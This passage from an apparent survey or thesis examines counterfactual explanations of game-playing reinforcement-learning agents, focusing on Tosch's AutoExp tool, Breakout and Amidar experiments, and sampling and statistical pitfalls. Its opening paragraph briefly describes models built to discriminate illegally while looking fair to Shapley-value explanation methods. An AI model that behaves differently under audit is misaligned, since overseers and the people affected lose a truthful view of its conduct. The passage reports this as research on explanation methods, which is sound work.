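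A neural network may give more or less arbitrary outputs for inputs unlike anything in its training. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that such outputs are not necessarily relevant to explaining predictions on ordinary inputs. It also describes models that other researchers built to exploit this weakness. These models discriminate illegally on ordinary data but behave differently on the unnatural inputs that a popular explanation method generates, so the explanations make them look fair.

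A similar worry applies to experiments that edit a network's internal activity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common techniques often push this activity outside its natural range. It calls the divergence harmless if it doesn't affect behaviour, and pernicious if it activates normally dormant pathways. Similarly, if a game-playing agent had a rule that it followed only when the wall had an enclosed hole, an experimenter who made such a hole could trigger the rule and wrongly conclude that it governs ordinary play.

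Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, goes further and requires a counterfactual state to be reachable by some sequence of actions from the current state or a recent one. A chess position without kings fails this requirement. The state must also be plausible, meaning that the agent's own policy could lead to it. Suppose a farmer asks why an AI system that avoids pesticides doesn't predict a higher yield. The answer "With more pesticide, the yield would be higher" may be true, but it misrepresents a system that would never apply pesticide.

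According to Gajcin, reachability also removes the need to check separately that a counterfactual respects cause and effect, because states reached through the environment's own actions obey its rules. In Amidar, however, those rules also make the enemies move together.

The plausibility requirement is too strict for finding out what an agent responds to. StayAlive and the memorising agent pass through the same states and take the same action in each, so no counterfactual limited to those states can tell them apart. Requiring only that a state be reachable is less of a problem, because many questions about Breakout can be answered with reachable states. For example, an experimenter could take over the controls for a second, push the paddle to the left and hand control back. StayAlive would return to the ball, while the memorising agent would continue with its list.

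When an experiment requires a state the agent could never reach, the result is easier to interpret if the agent's behaviour persists than if it collapses. If a trained agent keeps tracking the ball under a bizarre wall, that is good evidence that it tracks the ball. Witty and colleagues measured how far the activity in the network's last layer was from its activity on training data, and the distances were greatest for the changes that harmed performance most. The agent may therefore have stood still because the screen was unfamiliar, not because of anything specific to filled segments. One could check this by making an equally unfamiliar change that doesn't involve segments and seeing whether the agent also stops.

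### Drawing a value without regard to the rest of the state

A combination of attribute values can be strange even if each value is ordinary. AutoExp's default sampler draws from an attribute's marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in all recorded play. Tosch writes that to match her definition of a counterfactual explanation, the sampler should draw from the conditional distribution, which takes the rest of the state into account.

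Suppose an agent's recorded play consists of 1,000 frames, sorted by which part of the board the ball and paddle are in:

| | Paddle left | Paddle middle | Paddle right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball left | 190 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Ball middle | 10 | 580 | 10 | 600 |
| Ball right | 0 | 10 | 190 | 200 |

When the ball is on the right, the marginal distribution puts the paddle on the left with probability 0.2, in the middle with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.2. The conditional probabilities are 0, 0.05 and 0.95. One marginal draw in five therefore puts the paddle on the left, a combination that never occurred in play. Tosch warns about draws like the most likely one, the middle, because it is common overall but rare when the ball is on the right. Over all frames, the ball and paddle are in different parts of the board 4% of the time in play and 56% after marginal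 draws.

Conditional sampling has the opposite weakness. It would leave the paddle on the right in 95% of draws, so the experimenter would rarely see the ball and paddle apart, which is the problem interventions were supposed to solve. It is also difficult to carry out because, with more than 1,500 attributes, probably no recorded frame matches the current one on all the others. The experimenter therefore has to choose a few attributes to condition on. Tosch leaves this choice to AutoExp's users, who can select suitable recordings or estimate the distribution again.

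Researchers who explain predictions with Shapley values have argued over the same choice. A Shapley value divides a prediction among the input features by averaging how much each one adds as the features become known in different orders. The method has to fill in values for the features that are still unknown, and it can draw them from either the marginal or the conditional distribution. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for the marginal distribution, because setting a feature by intervention gives no information about the others. With the conditional distribution, a feature that the model ignores can appear to matter.

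The table shows how this can happen. An agent that moves right exactly when the ball is on the right, and ignores the paddle, would move right in 20% of frames. If we fix the paddle on the right and draw the ball's position from the conditional distribution, the ball is on the right 95% of the time, so the agent moves right 95% of the time. The paddle seems to have a large influence, although the agent never uses it. If we draw the ball's position from the marginal distribution instead, the agent still moves right 20% of the time.

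*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses conditional expectations based on how often the agent visits each state. It shows that a feature's contributions to the probability of an action average to zero over the agent's own play, so only the contributions in particular states are informative.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the choice between marginal and conditional draws as dependent on the question being asked. Marginal draws suit debugging and finding out how a model works, while conditional draws suit measuring how informative a feature is in the observed data. The paper also mentions a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation but allows only realistic combinations of feature values.

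The case for marginal sampling is stronger in experiments on agents, because the aim is to find out what the policy uses. But the experimenter doesn't have to sample from the whole range. Moving the paddle by at most 30 units in either direction, independently of the ball, would help separate the effects of the two positions while avoiding their most extreme combinations.

### Changes that the game undoes

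A reasonable edit can fail if the game recalculates the edited attribute. Tosch's example has three attributes that describe the ball's horizontal motion: velocity, direction and speed. Suppose the game sets direction and speed from velocity in every frame. In a causal model, do(direction = right) would remove the arrow from velocity to direction. Editing the state only overwrites the current value of direction, so the game restores the old direction when it next recalculates it from velocity.

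Tosch proposes an automatic test for this. Let s be the original state and s′ the edited one, and write |s − s′| for the number of attributes on which they differ. Let M be the game's transition function with its seed fixed. The test advances both states by one step with the same action a and counts the differences again:

- If |s − s′| > |M(s, a) − M(s′, a)|, the change has washed out, and the system should report an error.
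- If |s − s′| < |M(s, a) − M(s′, a)|, the change has had downstream effects, and the system should give a warning.

Suppose the ball is at position 100 with velocity −3, direction −1 (left) and speed 3. In each frame, the game recalculates direction and speed, then moves the ball. Without an edit, the ball moves to 97.

| Edit | Differences before the step | Differences after the step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
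| direction := +1 | direction | none | washed out |
| velocity := +3 | velocity | velocity, direction, ball.x | downstream effects |
| new colour for one brick | one colour value | the same colour value | neither |

Counting the attributes that differ can miss an edit that doesn't last. Suppose the game moves the ball first and recalculates the direction afterwards. If the direction is set to +1, the ball moves to 103 and the direction then returns to −1. The states differ in one attribute before the step and in one attribute after it, so the test passes, even though the difference is now in the ball's position rather than its direction. Comparing which attributes differ, not just how many, would reveal this.

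Tosch recommends removing washed-out attributes from the list of possible interventions, or grouping them with the attributes that control them. The table suggests how to find the right group: direction washes out when edited by itself, and it is among the attributes that change after an edit to velocity. We can therefore define a composite called "direction of travel", whose constituents are direction and velocity. To set it to d, the setter writes

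velocity := d × |velocity| and direction := d.

Setting the direction to +1 also changes the velocity to +3. In the next frame, the game calculates the direction from the velocity and gets +1, so the change lasts. The round-trip test for setters would have missed the original fault because it reads the value back immediately. Reading the value back one frame later would catch the fault.

Even a change that lasts one frame can affect the agent's action if the agent chooses that action from the edited state. Removing attributes whose changes don't last makes sense when the outcome comes later, such as a catch or a miss, but it could hide their influence on the agent's next move.

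### Interventions that leave the dynamics alone

Tosch also gives a preliminary definition of interventions that might affect the agent without affecting how the game runs. It concerns an intervention that changes s to s′ at any point in a recorded stretch of play. Let a be the action that the agent takes in the original state, a* the sequence of actions it goes on to take from there, and M* the result of running the game through that sequence. The intervention is stable if

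|s − s′| = |M(s, a) − M(s′, a)| implies |s − s′| = |M*(s, a*) − M*(s′, a*)|.

If the number of differences is the same after one step, it must still be the same later. Both versions receive the original agent's actions, so any new difference comes from the game and not from the agent's response.

As written, the definition includes the cases it should exclude, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Setting the direction to +1 reduces the number of differences from one to zero, so the first part is false and the washed-out change counts as stable. Tosch presumably meant that the number of differences must stay the same both after one step and later. Requiring the same attributes to differ throughout would be better still.

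Even the corrected definition would exclude most of the interesting variables in Breakout over a long enough stretch of play. If the paddle starts 40 units further left and then makes the same moves, it will eventually miss a ball it would otherwise have hit, and the number of lives will change. The same edit might satisfy the definition over a short stretch while the ball is far from everything. Changes to brick colours should satisfy it over any length of play, because the ball bounces off red and blue bricks in the same way.

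### Moving Amidar's enemies

In Toybox's version of Amidar, the enemies normally follow a lookup table that lists their position at each moment. To test whether an agent had learned to avoid enemies, Tosch and colleagues considered placing several of them close to the player. This edit alone would not have lasted, because each enemy would have jumped to the next position on its list, so they also had to change the rule by which enemies move.

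They tested an agent that had trained with the lookup table, under four movement rules:

| Rule | How the enemies move |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | They follow fixed loops. |
| Amidar movement | They travel diagonally and reverse their vertical or horizontal direction at the edges of the board. |
| Random | They choose a random direction at each junction. |
| Target | They turn at random until the player is in their line of sight, then move towards it. |

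The enemies usually start far from the player, so the agent made good progress early in the game under every rule. Points became harder to get as the enemies closed in. When the experimenters started the enemies close to the player, the agent did better than they expected. They found that it was using its jumps, which let the player get past enemies, at the beginning of the game.

Without jumps, results from the usual starting places were similar to before. But when the enemies started close by, the player died quickly under every rule except the lookup table. Surviving under the lookup table isn't evidence of skill, because the table moves the enemies away again. Tosch and colleagues conclude that the agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them.

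This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. Several enemies next to a player who can't jump might kill a skilled agent too. Training a benchmark agent under each new rule, as Witty and colleagues did for their changes, would show how long a good player could survive.

Changing a movement rule is also a bigger change than editing a state. Witty and colleagues classify it as a test of transfer to a new task. After a one-off edit, the game may return to situations the agent has encountered before, but under a new rule it may never do so. Setting a composite variable is a smaller change. If the software stored each enemy's place in the table as an attribute, a setter could change both the place and the position, and the enemy would continue along its usual loop from there. Witty and colleagues' shift of one enemy by 1 to 20 steps amounts to this. Such a shift can't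 put an enemy off its loop, but it leaves the rules of the game intact.

### Why it is hard to vary several factors at once

AutoExp changes one variable per run, whereas a factorial experiment changes several at once in planned combinations. With two ball positions and two wall colours, for example, it would test all four combinations. Every run provides information about both variables, and the experimenter can see whether they interact, as they would if the colour mattered only when the ball was on the left.

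The analysis assumes that each factor keeps the value it was given and that no factor changes another. This holds at the moment of intervention because the experimenter sets every factor directly, except when composites share constituents, since one setter then overrides the other. Tosch is concerned that the assumption may stop holding one step later.

Take the ball's velocity and direction as the two factors, and suppose the game recalculates direction before moving the ball:

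| Velocity set to | Direction set to | Direction after one step |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | left | left |
| −3 | right | left |
| +3 | left | right |
| +3 | right | right |

The experimenter planned four conditions but got two. For any outcome after this step, the analysis would attribute the whole effect to velocity and none to direction. In Tosch's example, however, direction and speed directly cause the outcome, and velocity acts only through them. The experiment would also seem to show that velocity and direction don't interact, even though it never tested the combinations that could reveal this. Downstream effects cause a similar problem, because changing one factor can change another partway through a run.

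The number of attributes is another obstacle. With two values for each of 1,500 attributes, a full factorial design has 2¹⁵⁰⁰ combinations (about 3.5 × 10⁴⁵¹). Fractional designs test only a selected subset. Some need little more than one run per attribute if the experimenter wants only the separate effect of each attribute and can assume that interactions are negligible, so Tosch's view that even fractional designs are intractable here is too pessimistic for that case. But detecting interactions is a main reason for running a factorial experiment, and 1,500 attributes form more than 1.1 million pairs. Many attributes are also continuous, so the experimenter has to decide which values to test.

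Tosch suggests that interventions that don't change the game's dynamics could form a factorial experiment. Brick colours are the obvious candidates. Breakout's wall has six rows, so giving each row one of two colours makes 64 combinations. An experimenter could run all of them from the same saved state to find out whether an agent reacts to one row, to several, or only to particular combinations.

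## Searching for counterfactual explanations by experiment

Someone who wants to explain a surprising move usually doesn't know which of the game's 1,500 attributes to change. AutoExp automates this search. It takes a recorded stretch of play, goes back to an earlier frame, changes one variable, and lets the agent play on to see whether things turn out differently. If they don't, it restores the frame and tries another change. The variable can be an atomic attribute or a composite that the user has defined. Tosch built AutoExp as a prototype. It often found changes that altered what happened, but it did not clearly show how any agent chooses its actions.

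### What counts as an outcome

A person watching Breakout might ask why the agent missed the ball. Tosch rephrases this as a question about what would have had to be different for the agent to hit it. To answer it, AutoExp needs two tests that it can run on any stretch of play. P is true if the event to be explained happened (here, a miss), and Q is true if the specified alternative happened (a hit). The pair (P, Q) is valid for an agent if

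- some stretch of the agent's ordinary play satisfies P, and some other stretch satisfies Q
- no stretch satisfies both.

Hitting and missing can both be false at the same time, for example while the ball is still moving up. They are not a valid pair for StayAlive, which never misses in ordinary play. Requiring a valid pair keeps AutoExp from searching for behaviour that an agent never shows, but it also rules out the sensible question of what would make StayAlive miss. No program can decide in general whether a pair is valid, so Tosch runs the agent for one game and checks whether both outcomes occur. A rare outcome could easily fail to appear in a single game.

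She defines eight outcomes for Breakout. Two are hitting and missing the ball. Four describe whether the paddle moves in the same direction as the ball, in the opposite direction, towards it or away from it, and each must hold for more than half of the frames. The last two are aiming left and aiming right. To detect aiming, the program divides the paddle into thirds and checks whether the ball's horizontal position stays within one of them. Because this test uses only the positions of the paddle and ball, an agent can "aim" by accident.

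### Strong and optimal explanations

The strong definition applies when the experimenter can fix the seeds of both the game and the agent. Let s be a saved state, f an intervention, and play(s) the stretch of play that follows from s. Then f is a strong counterfactual explanation if

P(play(s)) and Q(play(f(s))) are both true.

The agent misses if the experimenter leaves the state alone and hits if the experimenter edits it. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the edit must have caused the hit. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) uses a similar set-up, in which the random seed is an explicit variable in the causal model and each intervention starts a new branch of the simulation.

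Many edits may satisfy this definition. Tosch suggests that an "optimal" explanation would use the fewest variables, make Q as probable as possible and keep the new values close to the old ones. These aims can conflict, and the definition doesn't rank them. Moving the paddle 60 units might turn a miss into a hit almost every time, while moving the paddle 15 units and the ball 10 might do so slightly less often. The second edit is smaller but changes two variables. It is also unclear how to measure closeness across different kinds of variable, such as how many units of paddle movement equal one deleted brick. Tosch considers it too early to search for optimal explanations, so AutoExp returns the first one it finds. The explanation the user gets therefore depends on the order of the search.

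### The search

AutoExp works backwards from the end of the recorded stretch:

1. Go back just far enough that Q could still be detected in the remaining frames.
2. Pick a variable at random, with the same chance for each atomic attribute and each composite.
3. Draw a new value from the variable's sampler, write it into the state and let the agent play to the end of the stretch.
4. If Q is true, stop and return the edited state. Otherwise, restore the frame and try another value of the same variable, moving on to a new variable when the sampler stops producing new values.
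5. If every variable fails, double the distance from the end and start again.

A decimal attribute always has another value to try, so AutoExp needs a rule for when to stop. After a certain number of attempts, it divides the range of values already tried into intervals and accepts a new value only if it falls in an empty interval.

The timing of an intervention matters because an edit can come too late or too early. If the ball is one frame away from the centre of the paddle, the agent will hit it whatever action it takes. An edit could produce a miss by moving the paddle across the board, but that miss would not help explain the agent's decisions. If the edit comes too early, an agent such as StayAlive may have time to recover and hit the ball.

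Doubling the distance each time covers a long stretch in few tries, but it leaves large gaps. With a stretch of 64 frames and a starting distance of 3, AutoExp tries the frames 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 steps from the end. If an edit worked only between 30 and 40 steps back, the search would miss it. Tosch suggests picking a random distance within each doubled interval, so that repeated searches would try different frames.

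A bigger problem is that nearly all the attributes describe bricks, so AutoExp spends most of its time on them. Users can exclude attributes they consider irrelevant and add composites, but AutoExp is no more likely to select a composite than the red value of a single brick.

### Four levels of explanation

An edit can change the outcome without telling us anything about the agent. Tosch therefore ranks explanations by where the change comes from, with the most useful at the top:

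| Level | Source of the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent policy | The agent aims elsewhere because the top row has a new colour. |
| 2 | Outcome definition | Moving the paddle puts the ball over a different third of it, so the label changes from "aiming right" to "aiming left". |
| 3 | Environment dynamics | The edit puts the ball directly above the paddle, so the agent hits it. |
| 4 | Randomness | The agent happens to make a different random move in the second run. |

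Only a policy explanation is about the agent, because the others would hold for agents that work in completely different ways. For example, if the ball is just above the centre of the paddle, StayAlive will hit it, but so will an agent that never moves. The top row's colour is more informative because neither Breakout's physics nor the program that detects aiming depends on it, so a new colour can affect the aim only by affecting what the agent does.

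Tosch reserves the top level for variables that the policy uses but the outcome's definition does not. This makes policy explanations easy to recognise but excludes some correct ones. For example, StayAlive chooses its moves by comparing ball.x with paddle.x, and the definition of aiming uses the same two numbers. A perfect explanation of StayAlive's aim would therefore rank only as a fact about the outcome's definition.

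A more reliable way to separate the two would be a control run that repeats the edited run but forces the agent to make the same moves as in the original run. If the outcome still changes, the agent's response to the edit wasn't needed to produce the change. If the outcome changes only when the agent is free to respond, the policy must be involved, whichever variables define the outcome.

### Scripted agents

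Tosch tested AutoExp on four scripted agents, with 30 seeds for each of the eight outcomes and a limit of 12 hours per search. These searches used only atomic attributes and stretches of 64 frames.

Two of the agents, StayAlive and a variant that tries to escape loops, never use randomness. Their searches did not begin for most outcomes because P or Q had not occurred in ordinary play. Tosch wanted this result because it showed that AutoExp wasn't detecting outcomes that weren't there.

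The third agent, StayAliveJitter, also follows the ball's horizontal position but sometimes moves at random. For four of the outcomes, the searches for strong explanations ended as follows:

| Outcome to explain | Timed out | Ball's vertical position | Paddle's horizontal position | Ball's horizontal position or velocity | Brick attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming left | 14 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
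| Aiming right | 7 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing the ball | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Hitting the ball | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most common answer for aiming was the ball's vertical position. Neither StayAliveJitter's rule nor the definition of aiming uses it, so these 27 answers probably come from the game's physics. A ball that starts higher or lower bounces at a different time, which changes where it is relative to the paddle.

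The brick attributes are more worrying. Across all eight outcomes, six of the strong explanations were based on the colour of a single brick. Neither the physics nor StayAliveJitter's rule uses brick colour, so if the randomness had been fixed, changing a brick's colour would have changed nothing else in the run. Something besides the edit must therefore have differed between the runs.

One possible cause is that a run restored from a saved state can differ from the original run, even with the same seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found this fault in their own experiments in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They used an environment for language-model agents in which tools sometimes fail at random, but a fixed policy chose the actions instead of a language model. They saved the state at 24 points, restored each into new processes with the original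 seed, and compared what happened next. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved states did not record how far the program had got in its sequence of random numbers, so the restored copies used the same seed but started the sequence again from the beginning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored this position, every copy matched the original.

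It is unknown whether AutoExp had this fault, but simply restoring the state without an edit and checking whether P still happened would have revealed it. The strong definition requires this check, which AutoExp's published algorithm leaves out. The algorithm takes P from the recorded play, tests only whether Q is true after the edit, and stops if it is.

The fourth agent, Target, was a harder test because it tries to hit particular columns of bricks when the ball is near the paddle. Tosch predicted that widening the paddle might make Target miss. A wider paddle enlarges the zone in which Target relies on its forecast of the ball's path, and that forecast ignores bounces off the side walls. This effect would have been a good policy explanation, since a wider paddle should make the game easier. None of the strong searches found it. They mostly returned the positions of the ball and paddle,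 or attributes of individual bricks. Tosch thinks Target uses its most interesting variables too rarely for a random search to find them.

### Testing the weak definition

Experimenters can't always control an agent's randomness, so Tosch also gives a statistical definition. Writing Pr for probability, changing V from v to v′ is a weak counterfactual explanation if

Pr(Q | do(V = v′)) > Pr(P | V = v),

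with all other variables the same on both sides. The left side is the probability of the alternative after the edit, and the right side is the probability of the original outcome without it.

This is an odd comparison, because the two sides are about different outcomes. The usual way to measure an effect is to compare the probability of the same outcome with and without the edit:

Pr(Q | do(V = v′)) − Pr(Q | do(V = v)).

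Tosch's own data show the difference. In four searches, AutoExp had found that moving StayAliveJitter's paddle changed its aim from right to left. She reran the original and edited states with 100 seeds each:

| Paddle position, before and after | Aims right, unedited | Aims left, unedited | Aims left, edited | Weak definition compares | Change in aiming left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128.0, 139.8 | 5% | 0% | 6% | 6% with 5% | +6 points |
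| 8.0, 23.8 | 19% | 0% | 56% | 56% with 19% | +56 points |
| 224.0, 240.3 | 11% | 0% | 91% | 91% with 11% | +91 points |
| 100.0, 136.0 | 16% | 0% | 60% | 60% with 16% | +60 points |

(It isn't clear where these four searches come from. The published results for strong explanations list only two searches in which paddle position explained aiming right, and the results for weak explanations list none.)

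All four edits satisfy the weak definition, though the first does so by only one percentage point. The ordinary comparison for that edit is 6% with 0%. If the edit had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the edit probably has a small effect. But its main effect, which was not the target of the search, was to reduce how often the agent aimed straight up, from 60% of the unedited runs to 5% of the edited ones.

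The two comparisons agree on which edits pass in this table, but they can disagree. Suppose someone asks why the agent aimed right in the first state instead of straight up. Without any edit, it aims up 60% of the time and right 5% of the time. Changing the colour of a brick that the agent ignores leaves the probability of aiming up at 60%. That is greater than 5%, so the brick's colour is a weak explanation, even though the ordinary difference is zero.

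The definition can also reject a real cause. Suppose the question about the second state is why the agent aimed up and not left. The agent aimed up 55% of the time before the edit, and moving the paddle raises the probability of aiming left from 0% to 56%, so the edit barely passes. If the agent had aimed up 57% of the time before the edit, the edit would have failed despite the same 56-point rise.

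To screen out random explanations, Tosch proposes an additional check based on the odds ratio, which compares the odds of Q against P with and without the edit. This check would reject the brick's colour as an explanation. However, the odds ratio ignores runs in which neither outcome occurs. For the first paddle edit, the ratio is infinite because left occurred only with the edit and right only without it, even though at least 94% of the runs in each condition had neither outcome.

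Unedited reruns also matter because people ask for explanations of behaviour that stands out, and such behaviour is often unusual even for the agent in question. In the four states above, the agent aimed right in only 5% to 19% of the unedited runs. Rerunning the game without an edit would therefore make the behaviour disappear at least 81% of the time. An experimenter who compared a single edited run with the recorded one could easily conclude, wrongly, that the edit caused the change.

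Later work on language-model agents builds this comparison into the method. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a diagnosis by replacing one of the agent's actions and letting the agent continue from there five times. As a placebo, it also replays the original action from the same point five times, then compares the two success rates. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) reruns the original action at least three times and never uses the recorded run as the baseline. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats resampling a decision without editing it as a separate experiment that shows how sensitive the outcome is to that step. It also warns that this resamples every later random step, so the variation may come from those steps instead.

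### Searches with composite variables

Tosch tried composites on StayAliveJitter after many of the atomic searches timed out. She reasoned that the paddle's exact position might matter less than its distance from the ball. To explain why the agent aimed right, she added the Euclidean distance between the two and removed enough brick attributes to bring the total below 1,000. Only 2 of the 30 searches finished within six hours. One returned the paddle's horizontal position and the other returned the distance.

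For the next run she cut the list to fourteen variables, including the distance and two other composites. She also swapped the two outcomes, because the agent had aimed right too early in the game for AutoExp to search further back. AutoExp now started from a case where the agent had aimed left and searched for a change that would make it aim right.

The search took about five minutes and identified the distance as the explanation. The log shows that the timing of an edit mattered as much as the choice of variable. AutoExp made 72 edits at the first moment it tried, including nine to the distance, and none changed the outcome. It then moved to an earlier moment, where its first edit, again to the distance, changed the outcome.

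This is the best evidence that composites can help AutoExp, but it comes from one run with a shortened list of variables that strongly favoured the distance. Tosch had left out the positions of both the ball and the paddle, so the distance was the only variable that could move either object directly. AutoExp also, by luck, drew the distance first out of fourteen variables when it moved to the new frame.

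The result also doesn't show that StayAliveJitter uses the distance, which doesn't by itself determine which way the agent moves. If AutoExp's distance setter worked as published, it changed only the vertical distance. That affects neither the agent's rule nor the definition of aiming, so the explanation would be about the game's physics. If the setter moved the objects horizontally, the edit could have changed the aim just by putting the ball over another part of the paddle.

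The slow pace of this run helps explain why the others timed out. It made 73 edits in about 300 seconds, and at that rate a 12-hour search could make about 10,500. Trying eight values for each of 1,500 attributes would take 12,000 edits for just one moment in the game. Tosch recommends running many short searches and using the results to shorten the list of attributes.

### Trained agents

Tosch also applied AutoExp to ten agents that had learned to play Breakout with PPO2, an implementation of a common reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation). She ran 30 searches for each agent:

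| Result | Searches |
|---|---|
| Timed out after 12 hours | 195 |
| Paddle's horizontal position | 15 |
| Ball's horizontal position | 3 |
| Ball's horizontal velocity | 3 |
| An attribute that no other search named | 43 |
| Not accounted for | 41 |

The reported counts add up to 259 of the 300 searches, and Tosch doesn't explain the other 41. Perhaps P or Q never occurred in them, as happened with the scripted agents. She also doesn't say which outcome the searches were meant to explain.

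These searches used only atomic attributes, so they don't show whether composites help to explain trained agents. They also provide limited evidence about the agents themselves. Fifteen searches are unlikely to have returned the same attribute out of more than 1,500 by chance, so moving the paddle probably did change the outcome. But most of Tosch's outcomes depend on where the paddle is, so moving it could have had the same effect on an agent that ignores its own position.

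Of the 43 unrepeated answers, 42 were brick attributes. No visual attribute of a brick, such as its size or colour, came up more than once, which surprised Tosch. If AutoExp had picked these 42 answers at random from the 1,512 brick attributes, the chance of no repeats would have been better than even. The absence of repeats is therefore consistent with random moves by the agents and is not evidence that they ignore bricks.

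Tosch follows up only explanations that more than one search has found. This removes many chance findings, but it may also remove explanations that are correct in just one situation. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gives an example from a physics puzzle with a catapult. Under one seed, the solution bounces a ball off a deflector, so removing the deflector causes failure and shrinking another ball makes no difference. Under a different seed, the solution launches the ball directly, and the two results are reversed. Each explanation is correct for its own layout. A fairer test of an explanation found only once is to return to the state where AutoExp found it and rerun the same edit with many seeds, as Tosch did for the paddle.

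### Later automated searches

Other researchers have since automated parts of this process, though few look at whole stretches of play. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only six works that compare what an agent did with an alternative sequence of states and actions. One of these, *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024), uses an evolutionary algorithm to find small changes to an agent's actions that would have prevented a failure. ACTER shows what the agent should have done, while AutoExp looks for what would have had to be different in the agent's environment.

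EARL, a Python library, is probably the closest successor to AutoExp as a reusable tool. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests it on a simulated bike-sharing system, where the agent moves bikes between five stations and 38 numbers describe the state. One of the library's methods, RACCER-Rewind, goes back several steps and searches for a different sequence of actions that would have led to a state where the agent makes a different decision. Two related methods search forwards from the current state, and a fourth uses a trained neural network to generate the alternative state directly.

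All four methods found an alternative for 99 of 100 selected states. RACCER-Rewind took 71 seconds on average, and the other two search methods took 35 and 191. These results are much better than AutoExp's, but the task was easier because any change in the agent's next action counted as a success and the agent had many actions to choose from. AutoExp had to produce a particular outcome over many frames.

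The library's search methods reach every alternative state by acting in the simulation, so all of their states were plausible, compared with 82% of those from the neural network. But the alternatives that RACCER-Rewind found differed from the original in 59% of the features on average, or about 23 of the 38. The user learns of a situation in which the agent would have acted differently, but not which of the differences mattered. AutoExp avoids this problem by changing one variable at a time, but it risks creating states that the game would never produce. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people found the explanations useful.

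*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tests a system that takes the action a user expected and uses a learned model of the environment to generate an earlier state from which the agent would have chosen it. In the study, these explanations made people significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail.

A language model can guide the search by choosing the interventions. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system tested on simulated driving. In AXIS, a language model can remove a vehicle, add one, or test what would happen if a vehicle turned or changed lanes at a given time. The simulator goes back to that time and runs the alternative, and the model uses the result to choose its next query. To explain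 why a car had changed lanes, for instance, one model removed the vehicle merging in front of it and found that the car no longer needed to change lanes. The models usually stopped after about five queries, whereas AutoExp, which has no information about what the attributes mean, made 72 unsuccessful edits in its quickest reported search with composites.

For all five language models tested, explanations from AXIS scored higher for correctness than those from the same model without a simulator. The best average rose from 3.59 to 4.23 out of 5. However, another language model assigned these scores, and for AXIS, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the highest-scoring explanation from each series of questions, which a user would not know how to pick out. The models also experimented poorly in some ways, such as settling on an answer too early and giving too much weight to the latest result.

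When an agent is scripted, researchers can check a language model's conclusions about it against its code. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs by writing code that would make the same moves. The models could watch the hidden program play and write opponents to provoke informative behaviour, but they couldn't edit the game's state. Their reconstructions closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the hidden one. *RevengeBench* sets a more demanding standard than AutoExp, because a reconstruction has to predict the agent's moves in new games.

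Rahmani and colleagues also compared four of the models with and without the ability to design opponents. Scores ranged from 0 for identical moves to 1 for the maximum difference. Experiments improved the average score by 0.052 for DeepSeek v4 Pro and 0.013 for GPT-5, and made almost no difference for the other two. In one game, GPT-5.4-mini did worse with experiments (0.32) than without them (0.21). The stronger models tended to design opponents for a purpose, such as surviving long enough to lead the hidden program into varied situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing.

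## Tests on trained game-playing agents

AutoExp made changes more or less at random, and its results explained little about trained agents. Other researchers have learned more by starting with a specific claim about an agent and making a change whose result could refute it.

### Saliency maps and the Breakout tunnel

Many claims about agents are based on saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. One method blurs a small patch of the screen, measures how much the agent's preferences among actions change, and repeats this for every patch. Other methods hide a whole object or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. If a map highlights the gap in Breakout's wall, those pixels influence the agent's output, but the agent is not necessarily aiming for the gap.

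In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) checked how researchers support the claims about agents that they base on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in a set of 90 papers, all from 11 of them. Every claim treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also suggested what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. Some claims were hardly testable, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

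Making a saliency map involves intervening on the screen image rather than on the game's state. The game would never draw a blurred patch, and blurring doesn't correspond to any change in the ball, paddle or bricks. Atrey and colleagues instead edited the game's state in Toybox and let the game draw the new screen. They recommend "semantics-preserving" changes, which alter the state but keep the concept. For a composite variable, this means replacing one realisation of a value with another. A tunnel on the left and a tunnel on the right are both realisations of "there is a tunnel", so an agent that aims at tunnels in general should respond to both.

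One test used an agent trained to play Breakout with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It started from a frame in which the saliency map strongly highlighted a tunnel through the brick wall. Mirroring the wall moved the tunnel to the other side, but the highlighting around it changed in both pattern and intensity. The ball and paddle had stayed where they were, so the difference could have come from their position relative to the tunnel. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well ruled this out, because the highlighting still didn't match. In another test, sliding the wall left weakened the highlighting on the tunnel, and sliding it right strengthened the highlighting.

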